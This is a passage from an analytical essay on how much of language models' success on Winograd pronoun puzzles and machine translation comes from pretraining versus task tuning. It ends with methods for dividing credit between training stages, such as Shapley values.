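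The shortcuts also seem to have depended on how the researchers attached the task to the model. When RoBERTa reused the gap-filling output layer from its pretraining, it got 80.9% of the real pairs right but only 30% and 22% of the nonsense ones. This change removed most of the shortcuts without lowering the score on real pairs.

ALBERT's learning curve on WinoGrande is even harder to reconcile with the view that tuning supplied the knowledge. Before tuning, it got 17% of the pairs right. It reached 32% after 500 puzzles and 53% after 2,000, but the next 14,000 puzzles added only another 11 points. The first 2,000 puzzles seem unlikely to have contained most of the facts the test required. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may already have been in the model and that tuning may have taught it to make the comparison. That would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis,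 the claim that later training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

After tuning on the same 2,000 puzzles, BERT got both twins right 22% of the time and RoBERTa 16%, compared with ALBERT's 53%. The difference must therefore come from something other than the tuning data, such as the pretraining or the design of the network.

Stronger evidence came from GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many weights as RoBERTa. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports 88.3% on the original schemas with no examples in the prompt. The researchers put each noun in place of the pronoun and checked which one made the rest of the sentence more probable. Adding examples to the prompt hardly changed the score, which was 89.7% with one example and 88.6% with several.

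These are scores on single sentences, but they set a minimum for GPT-3's score on pairs. A score of 88.3% means 32 mistakes. Even if every mistake fell in a different pair, GPT-3 would have had both twins right in 104 of 136 pairs, or 76%. The RoBERTa system that trained on 41,000 puzzles got 79%.

GPT-3 may have been trained on some of the answers. Its developers found 132 of the schemas in its training text, though in a different format from the test. Accuracy was 2.6% lower on examples with no detected overlap, and the developers concluded that contamination had only a small effect. A check for overlapping text can miss a paraphrase or a discussion of an example, so the effect could be larger. Elazar and colleagues called the results impressive but said to take them "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

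WinoGrande is less exposed to this problem because its creators never published the test answers. GPT-3 scored 70.2% on it with no examples and 77.7% with at most a few dozen. RoBERTa reached 79.1% after fine-tuning on 41,000 puzzles. For this task, a much larger pretraining run could therefore replace nearly all of the tuning.

Tuning still mattered in 2019. Tuning on a small set of puzzles raised the scores of models of BERT's size by around ten points on the original schemas, and without tuning these models scored close to chance on WinoGrande. But every system that scored above 70% on the full set of original schemas had broad pretraining, and one of them, GPT-3, had no tuning on pronoun puzzles. The evidence that pretraining is necessary is therefore stronger than the evidence that tuning is. None of these studies tested this by training the same network from random weights on the same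 41,000 puzzles.

### How the question is posed

Some of the gains on Winograd schemas came from neither pretraining nor tuning. The SuperGLUE benchmark, a harder successor to GLUE, includes a version of the challenge in which a system sees a sentence and one noun and must say whether the pronoun refers to that noun. The official BERT system scored 64%, the same as a program that always gives the more common answer. RoBERTa later scored a reported 89%, but not all of that gain came from better pretraining.

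Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, noticed that the two systems handled the task differently. The BERT system gave a yes-or-no answer about one noun. The RoBERTa system found the other nouns in the sentence and picked whichever noun was most probable in the pronoun's place. Liu and colleagues tried both formats and several in between on both models, with 60 training runs for each combination. Switching to the RoBERTa system's format raised accuracy on the validation set by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT, with no change to the pretrained models.

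The effect was smaller on the 146 test questions, where combinations of the five best RoBERTa models scored 80% in the old format and 86% in the new one. Both question sets are small, and in most formats the results varied a lot with the random seed and training settings. Still, letting the model choose between nouns seems to add several points by itself. Liu and colleagues point out that this lets the model rule out an answer by finding a better one, without making it any better at reasoning.

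The format that worked best was also the one most like pretraining. With this format, RoBERTa filled a gap using its existing output layer instead of learning a new one from a few hundred examples, and its results varied much less from run to run. The format therefore affects how much a model can use its pretraining, and a low score before or even after tuning may only mean that the question was in an unfamiliar form.

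The format of WNLI, the ninth task in the GLUE benchmark, was a large part of why BERT at first seemed unable to learn the task at all. WNLI rewrites each schema as a statement and a conclusion. For example, given that the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, is it true that the demonstrators feared violence? The task had 634 training examples. Always giving the more common answer scored 65.1%, and no published model had beaten that when Kocijan and colleagues converted the questions back into fill-in-the-gap form. In that form, BERT-large scored 65.8% with no tuning on pronoun puzzles, 71.9% after tuning on the student-written puzzles, and 74.7% after tuning on the Wikipedia sentences as well.

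GPT-3 had similar trouble. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that it scored 57.7% on WNLI with a few examples in the prompt, while always choosing the more common answer would score 56.3%. It had scored 88.6% on the original schemas, also with a few examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model with a lot of post-training, reached 85.9% on WNLI. It may have become better at handling unfamiliar formats, or its developers may have trained it on tasks like this one.

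### Paraphrased schemas and newer models

A model that understands a schema should still get the answer right when the sentence is reworded. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WinoWhat* by rewriting WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the gap came at the end. Language models drafted the new sentences, and the researchers checked them by hand and corrected 433. They then ran open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, without tuning them for the task.

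Every model did worse on the reworded sentences. Llama 2 70B, the best of the main group, fell from 78% to 70%. The drop was much larger on a sample of 100 original schemas, where Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66%. Gemma 2 27B fell from 76% to 51% on the same sample, which is no better than guessing.

Memorization probably explains some of the difference between the two sets. Gevers and colleagues cite earlier counts in which 58% of the original schemas appeared in one large collection of training text and about 30% in another. They found only 22 WinoGrande validation sentences in the first collection and none in the second, and models did not do significantly better on those 22. But scores on WinoGrande still fell after rewording, so memorized sentences can't be the whole explanation.

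The remaining drop is hard to interpret because the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probability of the words after the gap. The reworded sentences have no words after the gap, so the researchers compared the probability of the nouns instead. Some paraphrases were also imperfect, with all three annotators accepting 85 of a sample of 100. Scores on the original sentences were sometimes surprisingly low too. Gemma 2 27B got 66% on WinoGrande in this study, while its developers had reported 83.7%.

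The results weaken one part of the case for pretraining. An untuned model scored 88% on the famous sentences but 66% on reworded ones, so GPT-3's similar score on the famous sentences may overstate what it had learned about pronouns. Its WinoGrande score is safer to rely on, though a test that reworded each sentence and kept the scoring the same would be more convincing.

Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are now old models. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with a few examples in the prompt, which is closer to the human score of 94%. For more recent models, the nearest evidence comes from a related problem. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests expressions whose meaning depends on context, such as "here" or "this". It measures balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on each type of answer so that a model can't score well by always giving the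 same one. GPT-5.2 scored 94% with extensive reasoning before answering, and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 94% and 97% depending on the settings. Both are general assistants with extensive post-training, so their scores don't separate the effects of pretraining and tuning the way the BERT experiments did.

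## Do neural translation systems count as narrow?

Engineers have often trained networks on translation alone, whereas the Winograd studies never tested a network trained only on pronoun puzzles. For several years the best translation programs were neural networks that learned almost entirely from pairs of translated sentences. In 2018 Microsoft announced that one of these networks translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did. If Microsoft was right, a clearly narrow system mastered a supposedly AI-complete task before general language models could. Other researchers disputed the claim within months, mainly because Microsoft had tested single sentences instead of whole articles.

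### The box in the pen

The best-known argument that translation needs general understanding is older than the term "AI-complete". Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University, made it in an appendix titled *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

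"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure for children. French has different words for these (*stylo* and *parc*), so a translator has to choose. English readers choose the enclosure immediately because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could do the same.

He considered and rejected two solutions. The first was to have the program look at more of the surrounding words. He called it a prejudice to think that enough context would always settle what a word means, and in this story none of the other words indicates the size of anything. The second was to give the program a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical" because people know a practically unlimited number of facts and can infer more when they need them.

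Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that Bar-Hillel's argument is about needing knowledge from outside language to work out what a word means, rather than about translation itself. The trophy and suitcase puzzle depends on the same kind of knowledge. Nirenburg (1995) summarized Bar-Hillel's position as saying that a machine has to process meaning to translate well without help.

Bar-Hillel's claim, though, was only about translation that is both fully automatic and as good as a competent human translator's. In the main report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he predicted that partly mechanized translation of high quality would be commercially available in the near future, with people doing the parts that machines couldn't. A program that produces useful drafts, or handles only easy sentences, is therefore no evidence against his claim.

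### Learning from sentence pairs

A neural translator works from the surrounding words, which Bar-Hillel thought could never be enough. Suppose one training pair is "The box is too large" and "La boîte est trop grande". The network's encoder turns each English word into a list of numbers that also reflects the other words in the sentence. Its decoder then produces the French from left to right. Before each word, it computes a weighted average of the encoder's lists, giving more weight to the English words that matter most for the next French word, and then assigns a probability to every word in its French vocabulary.

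If *x* is the English sentence and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the French words, the probability of the whole translation is:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|y₁, x) × P(y₃|y₁, y₂, x) × …

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability, summed over the words. If the network gives "grande" a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.6 to the loss, but at a probability of 0.8 it adds only 0.2.

Nobody gives the network a definition of a box, but it learns to keep track of the fact that *boîte* is feminine because it can't otherwise predict "grande" instead of "grand". Similarly, if the training pairs usually translate "pen" as an enclosure when pigs, toddlers or bulky objects are in it, the network can learn that pattern, and with it a little of the knowledge Bar-Hillel wanted to put in an encyclopedia. How much it can learn this way depends on how often facts about the world affect translations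 in the data.

Google put a system like this into Google Translate in 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues described it in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). For the published benchmarks, they trained models on 36 million English–French pairs and 5 million English–German pairs from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that distributes training data. On English–French, a combination of eight networks scored 41.2 on BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with a human translation. An older system that pieced together translations of short phrases had scored 37.0.

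The researchers also trained the system on Google's own data, which was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the WMT data for a given language pair. Bilingual raters then used a scale from 0 to 6 to score translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the neural one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Chinese to English was harder, with averages of 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64 in the same order. Wu and colleagues described the test sentences as isolated and simple.

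Microsoft's claim came two years later, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018). Their main training set had about 18 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They added refinements such as a second pass in which the network revised its first draft, and they combined the outputs of several networks. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. The best system and a new professional translation both averaged about 69. Hassan and colleagues had defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores, so the system met their definition.

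Both systems are translators trained from scratch, so they are clearly narrow on all four criteria. Microsoft did use some untranslated news text, but only to improve the translator. The strongest objection is that tens of millions of training sentences cover a great many subjects, but each network learned about those subjects only as far as doing so helped it translate.

### The dispute over human parity

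Microsoft's network translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the article, and the crowd workers also judged sentences separately, so an error that shows up only when someone reads the whole article could not lower the score. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translation, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. Some judged adequacy, which is how well the translation preserved the meaning of the Chinese, and others judged how fluent the English was.

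| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the translators judged adequacy, they showed no statistically significant preference between the machine and human versions of single sentences, which is consistent with Microsoft's result, but they significantly preferred the human versions of whole documents. They preferred the English of the human versions in both cases. One article was about a feature of the Chinese app WeChat that helps people get a blocking car moved. Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences might not notice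 a problem, but someone reading the whole article would be unsure whether the names referred to the same app.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified more problems with the claim of human parity. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the structure of the original language, so it is easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than the machine translation. The study also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling the human and machine versions apart. The human translations also contained errors, which would have made parity easier to reach.

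These results leave open whether translators trained only on sentence pairs could match people. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) built such a system, called CUBBITT, to translate English news into Czech. In *Transforming Machine Translation*, they reported that raters who could see the surrounding text judged it better than a professional agency's translation at preserving meaning, but rated the agency's version more fluent. This is probably the best result for the narrow side, but it covered only one kind of text in one language direction, and researchers had gathered an unusually large amount of translated text for English and Czech.

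Narrow systems count against AI-completeness only if they have done the task that people called AI-complete. Bar-Hillel's claim was about translating arbitrary text as well as a good human translator. Microsoft's test covered isolated news sentences, half of which were originally written in English. Translating those sentences well is an achievement, but most of them can be translated without working out anything like where the toy box was. Microsoft's system fell behind on the document tests, which targeted cases where a translator has to keep track of what the text is about.

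A defender of AI-completeness can always find a harder text, so there is a risk of raising the standard whenever a system meets it, but the demand for whole documents predates 2018. Bar-Hillel's example already takes several sentences, and "the box was in the pen" is ambiguous partly because a reader needs the earlier sentences to know that it is a toy box.

### Translations in PaLM's training data

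The next major change came from models not built to translate. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google introduced in 2022, was trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Its developers did not deliberately include translation examples, but it translated surprisingly well when prompted. It looked like a general model that had picked up translation as a by-product of learning language.

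In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for another explanation. They used a program that identified the language of each word in PaLM's training text to find passages in more than one language. They then compared the sentences in those passages to find pairs with the same meaning. About 1.4% of passages in the training text were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. Because the training text is so large, this amounted to more than 30 million sentence pairs in at least 44 languages.

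Google's 2016 benchmark system learned English–French translation from 36 million sentence pairs. PaLM's training data accidentally included about as many pairs, but spread over many languages. The pairs had recognizable layouts, such as a label naming the language before each version. When Briakou and colleagues copied the most common layouts into their prompts, PaLM's translations out of English improved.

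They also trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on versions of the data with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, but less so for the larger model. They didn't repeat this with the full PaLM, which would have been very expensive. The trend suggests that bigger models depend less on direct examples, perhaps because they can connect languages through names, numbers, shared topics and loanwords. But two model sizes aren't enough to predict what would happen at the full PaLM's 540 billion weights.

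PaLM's pretraining data included millions of translated pairs, so we can't assume that an ability like its zero-shot translation came from general knowledge just because developers never tuned the model for it. But PaLM is hardly a narrow translator, since the same weights could answer questions and write code, and translated pairs were a tiny part of its training data.

### Tuning a general model to translate

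In 2023, most smaller open models translated badly when prompted. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to improve one using little translated text. They started with the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2, a general model from Meta pretrained mostly on English text. They first trained it on ordinary text in six languages, without any translations, and then fine-tuned it on about 58,000 high-quality sentence pairs covering five language pairs. They called the result ALMA.

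Across ten translation directions, ALMA scored on average more than 12 points higher than untuned LLaMA-2 on both BLEU and COMET, an automatic measure that tracks human judgments more closely than BLEU does. It also did better on average than NLLB, a 54-billion-weight model that Meta built specifically for translation and trained on billions of sentence pairs. ALMA needed far fewer translations, although the 7-billion-weight version was also trained on up to 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text in the first stage. That is a lot of training to call a small adjustment, but it is only about 1% of LLaMA-2's original pretraining.

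When Xu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2 on English–Russian translation pairs without the extra text, 10,000 to 100,000 pairs worked better than 5 million or 20 million. They suspected that the larger sets diluted what the model already knew. A network that starts from random weights usually keeps improving with that much data, so LLaMA-2 seems to have learned something different from the pairs. It may mostly have learned to use its existing knowledge of both languages, though its pretraining text could also have contained accidental translations, as PaLM's did. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a model with public training data, so the English–French measurements on the open Olmo models are useful.

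ALMA started as a broad model, but people used it as a translator, so it is mixed in much the same way as BERT after tuning on pronoun puzzles. Tuning may also have removed its breadth. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) observed in *Tower+* that tuning a language model for translation often makes it worse at conversation, reasoning and following instructions, and that their own earlier Tower models had this problem.

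The Tower+ paper measures how much general ability models lose when they are trained for translation. It tests models on translation and on open-ended requests in several languages, with another model judging which answer is better. It also introduces a test in which the model must translate while following extra instructions. The Tower+ models come in three sizes, from 2 to 72 billion weights. They were trained on translations mixed with many other kinds of instructions, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The largest was among the best open models on both translation and general requests.

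The loss of general ability was real, but it came from the developers' choice of tuning data. Fine-tuning for translation can produce a specialist that is bad at everything else, or a model that translates better and can still chat. A model that keeps its general skills can still lose other useful ones. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues concluded in the title of a paper that general methods for preventing forgetting do not preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about translation. The paper is listed on the program in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

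### Who leads now

Each year, WMT asks participants to translate new texts, and people judge the results. General models took the lead in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system overall and most participants had fine-tuned a language model (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The following year, the organizers chose harder texts and gave systems whole multi-paragraph documents. They evaluated 60 systems, including participants' entries, language models and commercial translation services (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

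Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, according to Lingohub, a translation software company. In *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, Dranch (2025) noted that language models beat dedicated translation engines, including those from Google, DeepL and Yandex, on all the tasks. This is evidence that broad pretraining helps, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the commercial engines also have to be fast and cheap, and their developers don't publish what is in them.

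A tuned model could look better than Gemini when translations are scored automatically rather than by people. Tencent's translation model Hunyuan-MT came first in nearly every language pair in the preliminary automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic scores can favor systems that generate several translations and use a similar automatic score to choose one.

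The 2026 contest was closer to the task that Bar-Hillel had in mind. It covered 23 translation directions, and systems received instructions about matters such as formality, vocabulary and style. Failing to follow them counted as a translation error (WMT, 2026). LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) lists average ranks from the human evaluation, where 1 would mean first place in every language pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.8, Qwen-MT-Lumen 6.8 and GPT-5.5 8.6, but the list covers only some of the systems, so it doesn't show which one won.

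Lumen's translation model has only 14 billion weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues described how they built it in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026). They continued pretraining on text that matched the contest's subjects and languages, tuned the model on translation, and trained it further on a judge model's scores. They also used a general model with 32 billion weights to teach it to follow instructions. A specialized model can compete with much larger general ones, but this one got some of its ability from general models, first through its pretrained weights and later by learning from the larger model.

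Others did no translation training of their own. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, prompted two general models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Each model translated a document and then revised its translation seven times. Gemini compared the versions in pairs and chose the one that won most often.

The most recent comparison of tuned and general models is *Hy-MT3* (2026), in which Tencent's Hunyuan team tested its new translation model and many others on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs. Language models scored the translations under two different procedures.

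| System | Type | Tencent's score | Second automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | General | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | General | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | General | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without reasoning | General | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Tuned for translation | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |
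| Tower+, largest version | Tuned for translation | 65.6 | 64.1 |

The order at the top is not reliable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two judges behind Tencent's score, so it partly graded itself, and the lead shrinks on the other score. Automatic judges are also poor at picking the best translation. When Wu and colleagues gave various models eight English–Chinese translations of the same text, even the best judge picked the one people had rated highest only 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The much larger gap between the top five systems and the bottom two is more believable. Tower+ is at a disadvantage because the contest included languages, such as Kazakh and Thai, that its developers hadn't trained it to translate.

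Data for particular languages still matters a lot. Tencent's previous model covered 38 languages and scored 63.9 when translating between Chinese and 64 less common languages outside that set. Hy-MT3 covers 102 languages and scored 91.5 on the same test, so the older model's broad pretraining was evidently not enough on its own.

### What remains hard

High scores on older tests can hide how many errors remain. Cohere's translation team wrote in *North Small Translate* (2026) that the best systems had mostly "solved" a popular test set based on the 2024 contest, and that the 2026 texts were significantly harder. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 errors that evaluators marked in 102,060 items from the 2026 translations, an average of more than five per item. The evaluators rated about half of these errors as major. The totals include weak systems as well as strong ones.

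Translation systems also make mistakes on everyday text. When the Hunyuan team checked its previous model on 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of the translations had at least one accuracy problem, and 21% left something out or added something. The new model makes mistranslations in 43% fewer samples, but many remain.

It is less clear that people do better. Kim, Park and Kim ranked the 2026 systems with an automatic method in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, behind many of the machines. The method may rank machine output too highly for its polished style, so these results don't prove that machines have overtaken translators. They do suggest that people still improve machine drafts by correcting them, which is roughly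 how Bar-Hillel expected good mechanized translation to work.

### Narrow, general or mixed

| System | How it learned to translate | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system, Microsoft's 2018 system, CUBBITT | Mostly sentence pairs | Clearly narrow |
| PaLM | Broad text that happened to contain translations | General, with some accidental task training |
| ALMA | Broad pretraining, then text in six languages and about 58,000 pairs | Mixed |
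| Tower+ | Broad pretraining, then translation along with many other tasks | Mixed, but close to general |
| Lumen, Hy-MT3 | Broad pretraining, then extensive translation training | Mixed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 | Broad pretraining and largely undisclosed post-training | General in use, with an unknown amount of task training |

The systems that were certainly narrow did well on news, mostly sentence by sentence, but Microsoft's did worse than people on whole documents. All the systems that now do best on long documents with instructions started from broad pretraining, although some were also trained heavily on translation. The claim that a narrow method solved translation is therefore true of a smaller task than the one Bar-Hillel described.

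A network trained only on sentence pairs might still be able to do the larger task. To find out, someone would have to train it on whole translated documents, using about as much computing power as a modern language model requires. Companies have little reason to try, since a pretrained model is already available and useful for other things. The lack of such a network among the leading systems is therefore only weak evidence that a narrow translator couldn't do the larger task.

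## Can credit for one result be divided between two stages of training?

Nobody has published a score for a BERT trained only on pronoun puzzles, and nobody seems to have trained a modern-sized translator without broad pretraining. Without these scores, any estimate of how much each stage contributed to a result is partly guesswork. Even with a complete set of scores, reasonable methods of dividing the credit can disagree.

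### The four scores

To separate the effects of two training stages, researchers need to test the same network with neither stage, with pretraining only, with tuning only, and with both. We have three of these four scores for BERT-large on the 273 Winograd sentences.

| | No tuning on puzzles | Tuned on about 1,300 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| **No pretraining** | 50% (guessing) | Unknown |
| **Pretraining** | 61.9% | 71.4% |

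The bottom row comes from the before-and-after test by Kocijan and colleagues. To fill the gap, someone would have to train BERT-large from random weights on the same puzzles, using settings chosen for that purpose. The settings that Kocijan and colleagues tried all change the weights very slowly, which suits a network that already works but might leave a random one almost unchanged.

Researchers have made this comparison on other tasks. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), which covers models of brain recordings, pairs each tuned model with a network of the same design trained from random weights, using six amounts of labeled data. The pretrained model doesn't always score higher. In *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026), where the task was to predict the next step in a process, the smallest networks trained from scratch scored higher than much larger tuned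 versions of GPT-2 and Qwen-3. So we can't assume that the unknown score is close to 50%.

### Bricks and mortar

Even a full set of scores may not give each stage a definite share of the credit. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article about genes and environment, explains why with the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays the bricks while the other prepares the mortar, it makes no sense to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar, because each man's work is useful only with the other's.

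Lewontin allowed an exception for additive effects, which we can separate because each cause adds the same amount whatever the other is doing. The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed a case like this in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, we can calculate the acceleration each would produce alone, and the two add up to the total. Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed from which cause made more difference. The second depends on what we compare the actual case with.

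The effects of pretraining and tuning don't appear to be additive. Kocijan and colleagues tuned three pretrained models on the same puzzles, which added 9.5 points to BERT-large, 5.9 to the smaller BERT-base and 12.1 to the first GPT model, so the gain from the puzzles depended on the model being tuned. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, 2026) provides some theoretical support. In the simplified mathematical model of training it studied, better pretraining made later stages less sensitive to noisy labels.

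We can measure how far two stages are from being additive with a quantity called the interaction:

interaction = both − pretraining only − tuning only + neither

A positive interaction means that the two stages together add more than the sum of their separate gains, and a negative one means that their gains overlap. Kocijan and colleagues didn't report all four scores for pretraining and tuning, but they did for two kinds of extra training given to BERT-large, one on the gap-filling sentences from Wikipedia and one on the student-written puzzles. On the Winograd sentences, the Wikipedia material alone added nothing, the puzzles alone added 9.5 points, and both together added 10.6, so the interaction was +1.1. On WNLI, the reworded version of the task, the Wikipedia material alone added 5.4 points, the puzzles alone added 6.1, and both together added only 8.9, so the interaction was −2.6.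 Both tests are small enough that differences of this size could be luck, but two kinds of training may reinforce each other on one test and overlap on another.

### Dividing 21.4 points

Fine-tuned BERT-large scored 21.4 points above chance. The simplest way to divide these points is to follow the order of training. Pretraining raised the score from 50% to 61.9%, so it gets credit for 11.9 points, and fine-tuning gets credit for the other 9.5.

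This method can do without the missing score only because it credits the whole interaction to tuning. If a random network would have learned nothing from the puzzles, all of tuning's 9.5 points depended on pretraining, and it's not obvious why tuning should get all the credit for them.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, treats the stages more evenly. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) describes it as the "most fair" way to share what a team has earned. To calculate it, we list every order in which the members could join the team, note how much each one adds on joining, and average those amounts over all the orders. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) explains that no other rule satisfies the same set of conditions, including that members with equal effects get equal scores.

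With only two stages there are two orders. If *t* is the unknown score for tuning without pretraining, the shares are:

pretraining = ½ × [(61.9 − 50) + (71.4 − *t*)]

tuning = ½ × [(*t* − 50) + (71.4 − 61.9)]

"Tuning first" means comparing an untrained network with one trained only on the puzzles, then comparing the puzzle-only network with one that had both stages. The formulas therefore don't require running the two stages in reverse order.

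Assume that *t* is 50, so that tuning alone achieves nothing. The interaction is then 9.5 points. The ordinary Shapley value divides interactions equally, as *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) points out, so each stage receives half. This gives pretraining a total of 16.65 points and tuning 4.75. The table shows the split under other assumptions.

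| Assumed score for tuning alone | Pretraining's share | Tuning's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.65 | 4.75 |
| 55% | 14.15 | 7.25 |
| 59.5% | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| 63% | 10.15 | 11.25 |

At 59.5% the effects would be additive, and the Shapley value would match the division by training order. Above 61.9%, tuning would get more credit than pretraining.

The last row uses the higher of the two published scores for the older network, which was trained on the same puzzles without a pretrained language model. The lower score, 56%, would give shares of 13.65 and 7.75. That network is only a rough guide to BERT, and Kocijan and colleagues noted that its developers did not report removing the puzzles that reappear in the Winograd test. Training BERT-large from scratch would show which row is closest to the truth.

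Even after that experiment, we would have to choose a method. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced a version of the Shapley value that can count only the orders consistent with known cause and effect. Pretraining always comes before tuning, so only one order would remain, and the split would again be 11.9 and 9.5. The choice of method can change which stage seems more important. The first GPT model scored 55.3% before tuning and 67.4% after it. If we assign credit in training order, tuning gets 12.1 of the 17.4 points above chance. If we use the Shapley value, again assuming that tuning alone would stay at 50%, pretraining gets 11.35 points and tuning gets 6.05.

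### How much would skipping a stage cost?

Another approach is to estimate how much worse the model would be without each stage, which is how *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect. Skipping tuning would lower BERT-large's score by 9.5 points. If tuning alone would leave it at 50%, skipping pretraining would lower the score by 21.4 points, which is the entire gain. The two losses add up to 30.9 points, more than the total gain, because both include the interaction between the stages. These losses help identify which stages a result depended on, but they don't divide the credit between them.

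Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the losses without retraining the model. Their method uses a record of the training steps to calculate roughly how a change at one step would affect the final model. They checked the estimates by retraining models with one of three stages left out. On a set of face photographs, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.55 for the first stage and 0.84 for the last. On chest X-rays, estimates for the last stage were the least accurate. In theory, though, the possible error grows exponentially with the number of steps after a stage begins, so pretraining should be especially hard to assess. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for very large models.

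### A study of who did what to whom

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, divided the credit for a different language task: identifying semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, and where or when. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the one acting and the park is the location. They gave a model a sentence and a question such as "Where did someone take a walk?", and the model had to mark the words that answered it. They scored the overlap between the marked words and the right answer from 0 to 100.

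The researchers pretrained networks of four sizes on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and compared three conditions. The main layers kept their random weights in the "untrained" condition and their pretrained weights in the "frozen" condition. In the third condition, the researchers tuned the whole pretrained network on the questions. They counted the difference between the untrained and frozen scores as pretraining's contribution, and the difference between the frozen and fully tuned scores as tuning's.

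| Weights in the main layers | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Fully tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Pretraining's part | 12.1 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Tuning's part | 8.2 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 21.1 |

Griffiths and Musolesi describe pretraining's contribution as roughly constant, but it grew by about half, while tuning's contribution more than doubled. They conclude that information about semantic roles is partly present after pretraining, and that tuning becomes more effective as models grow.

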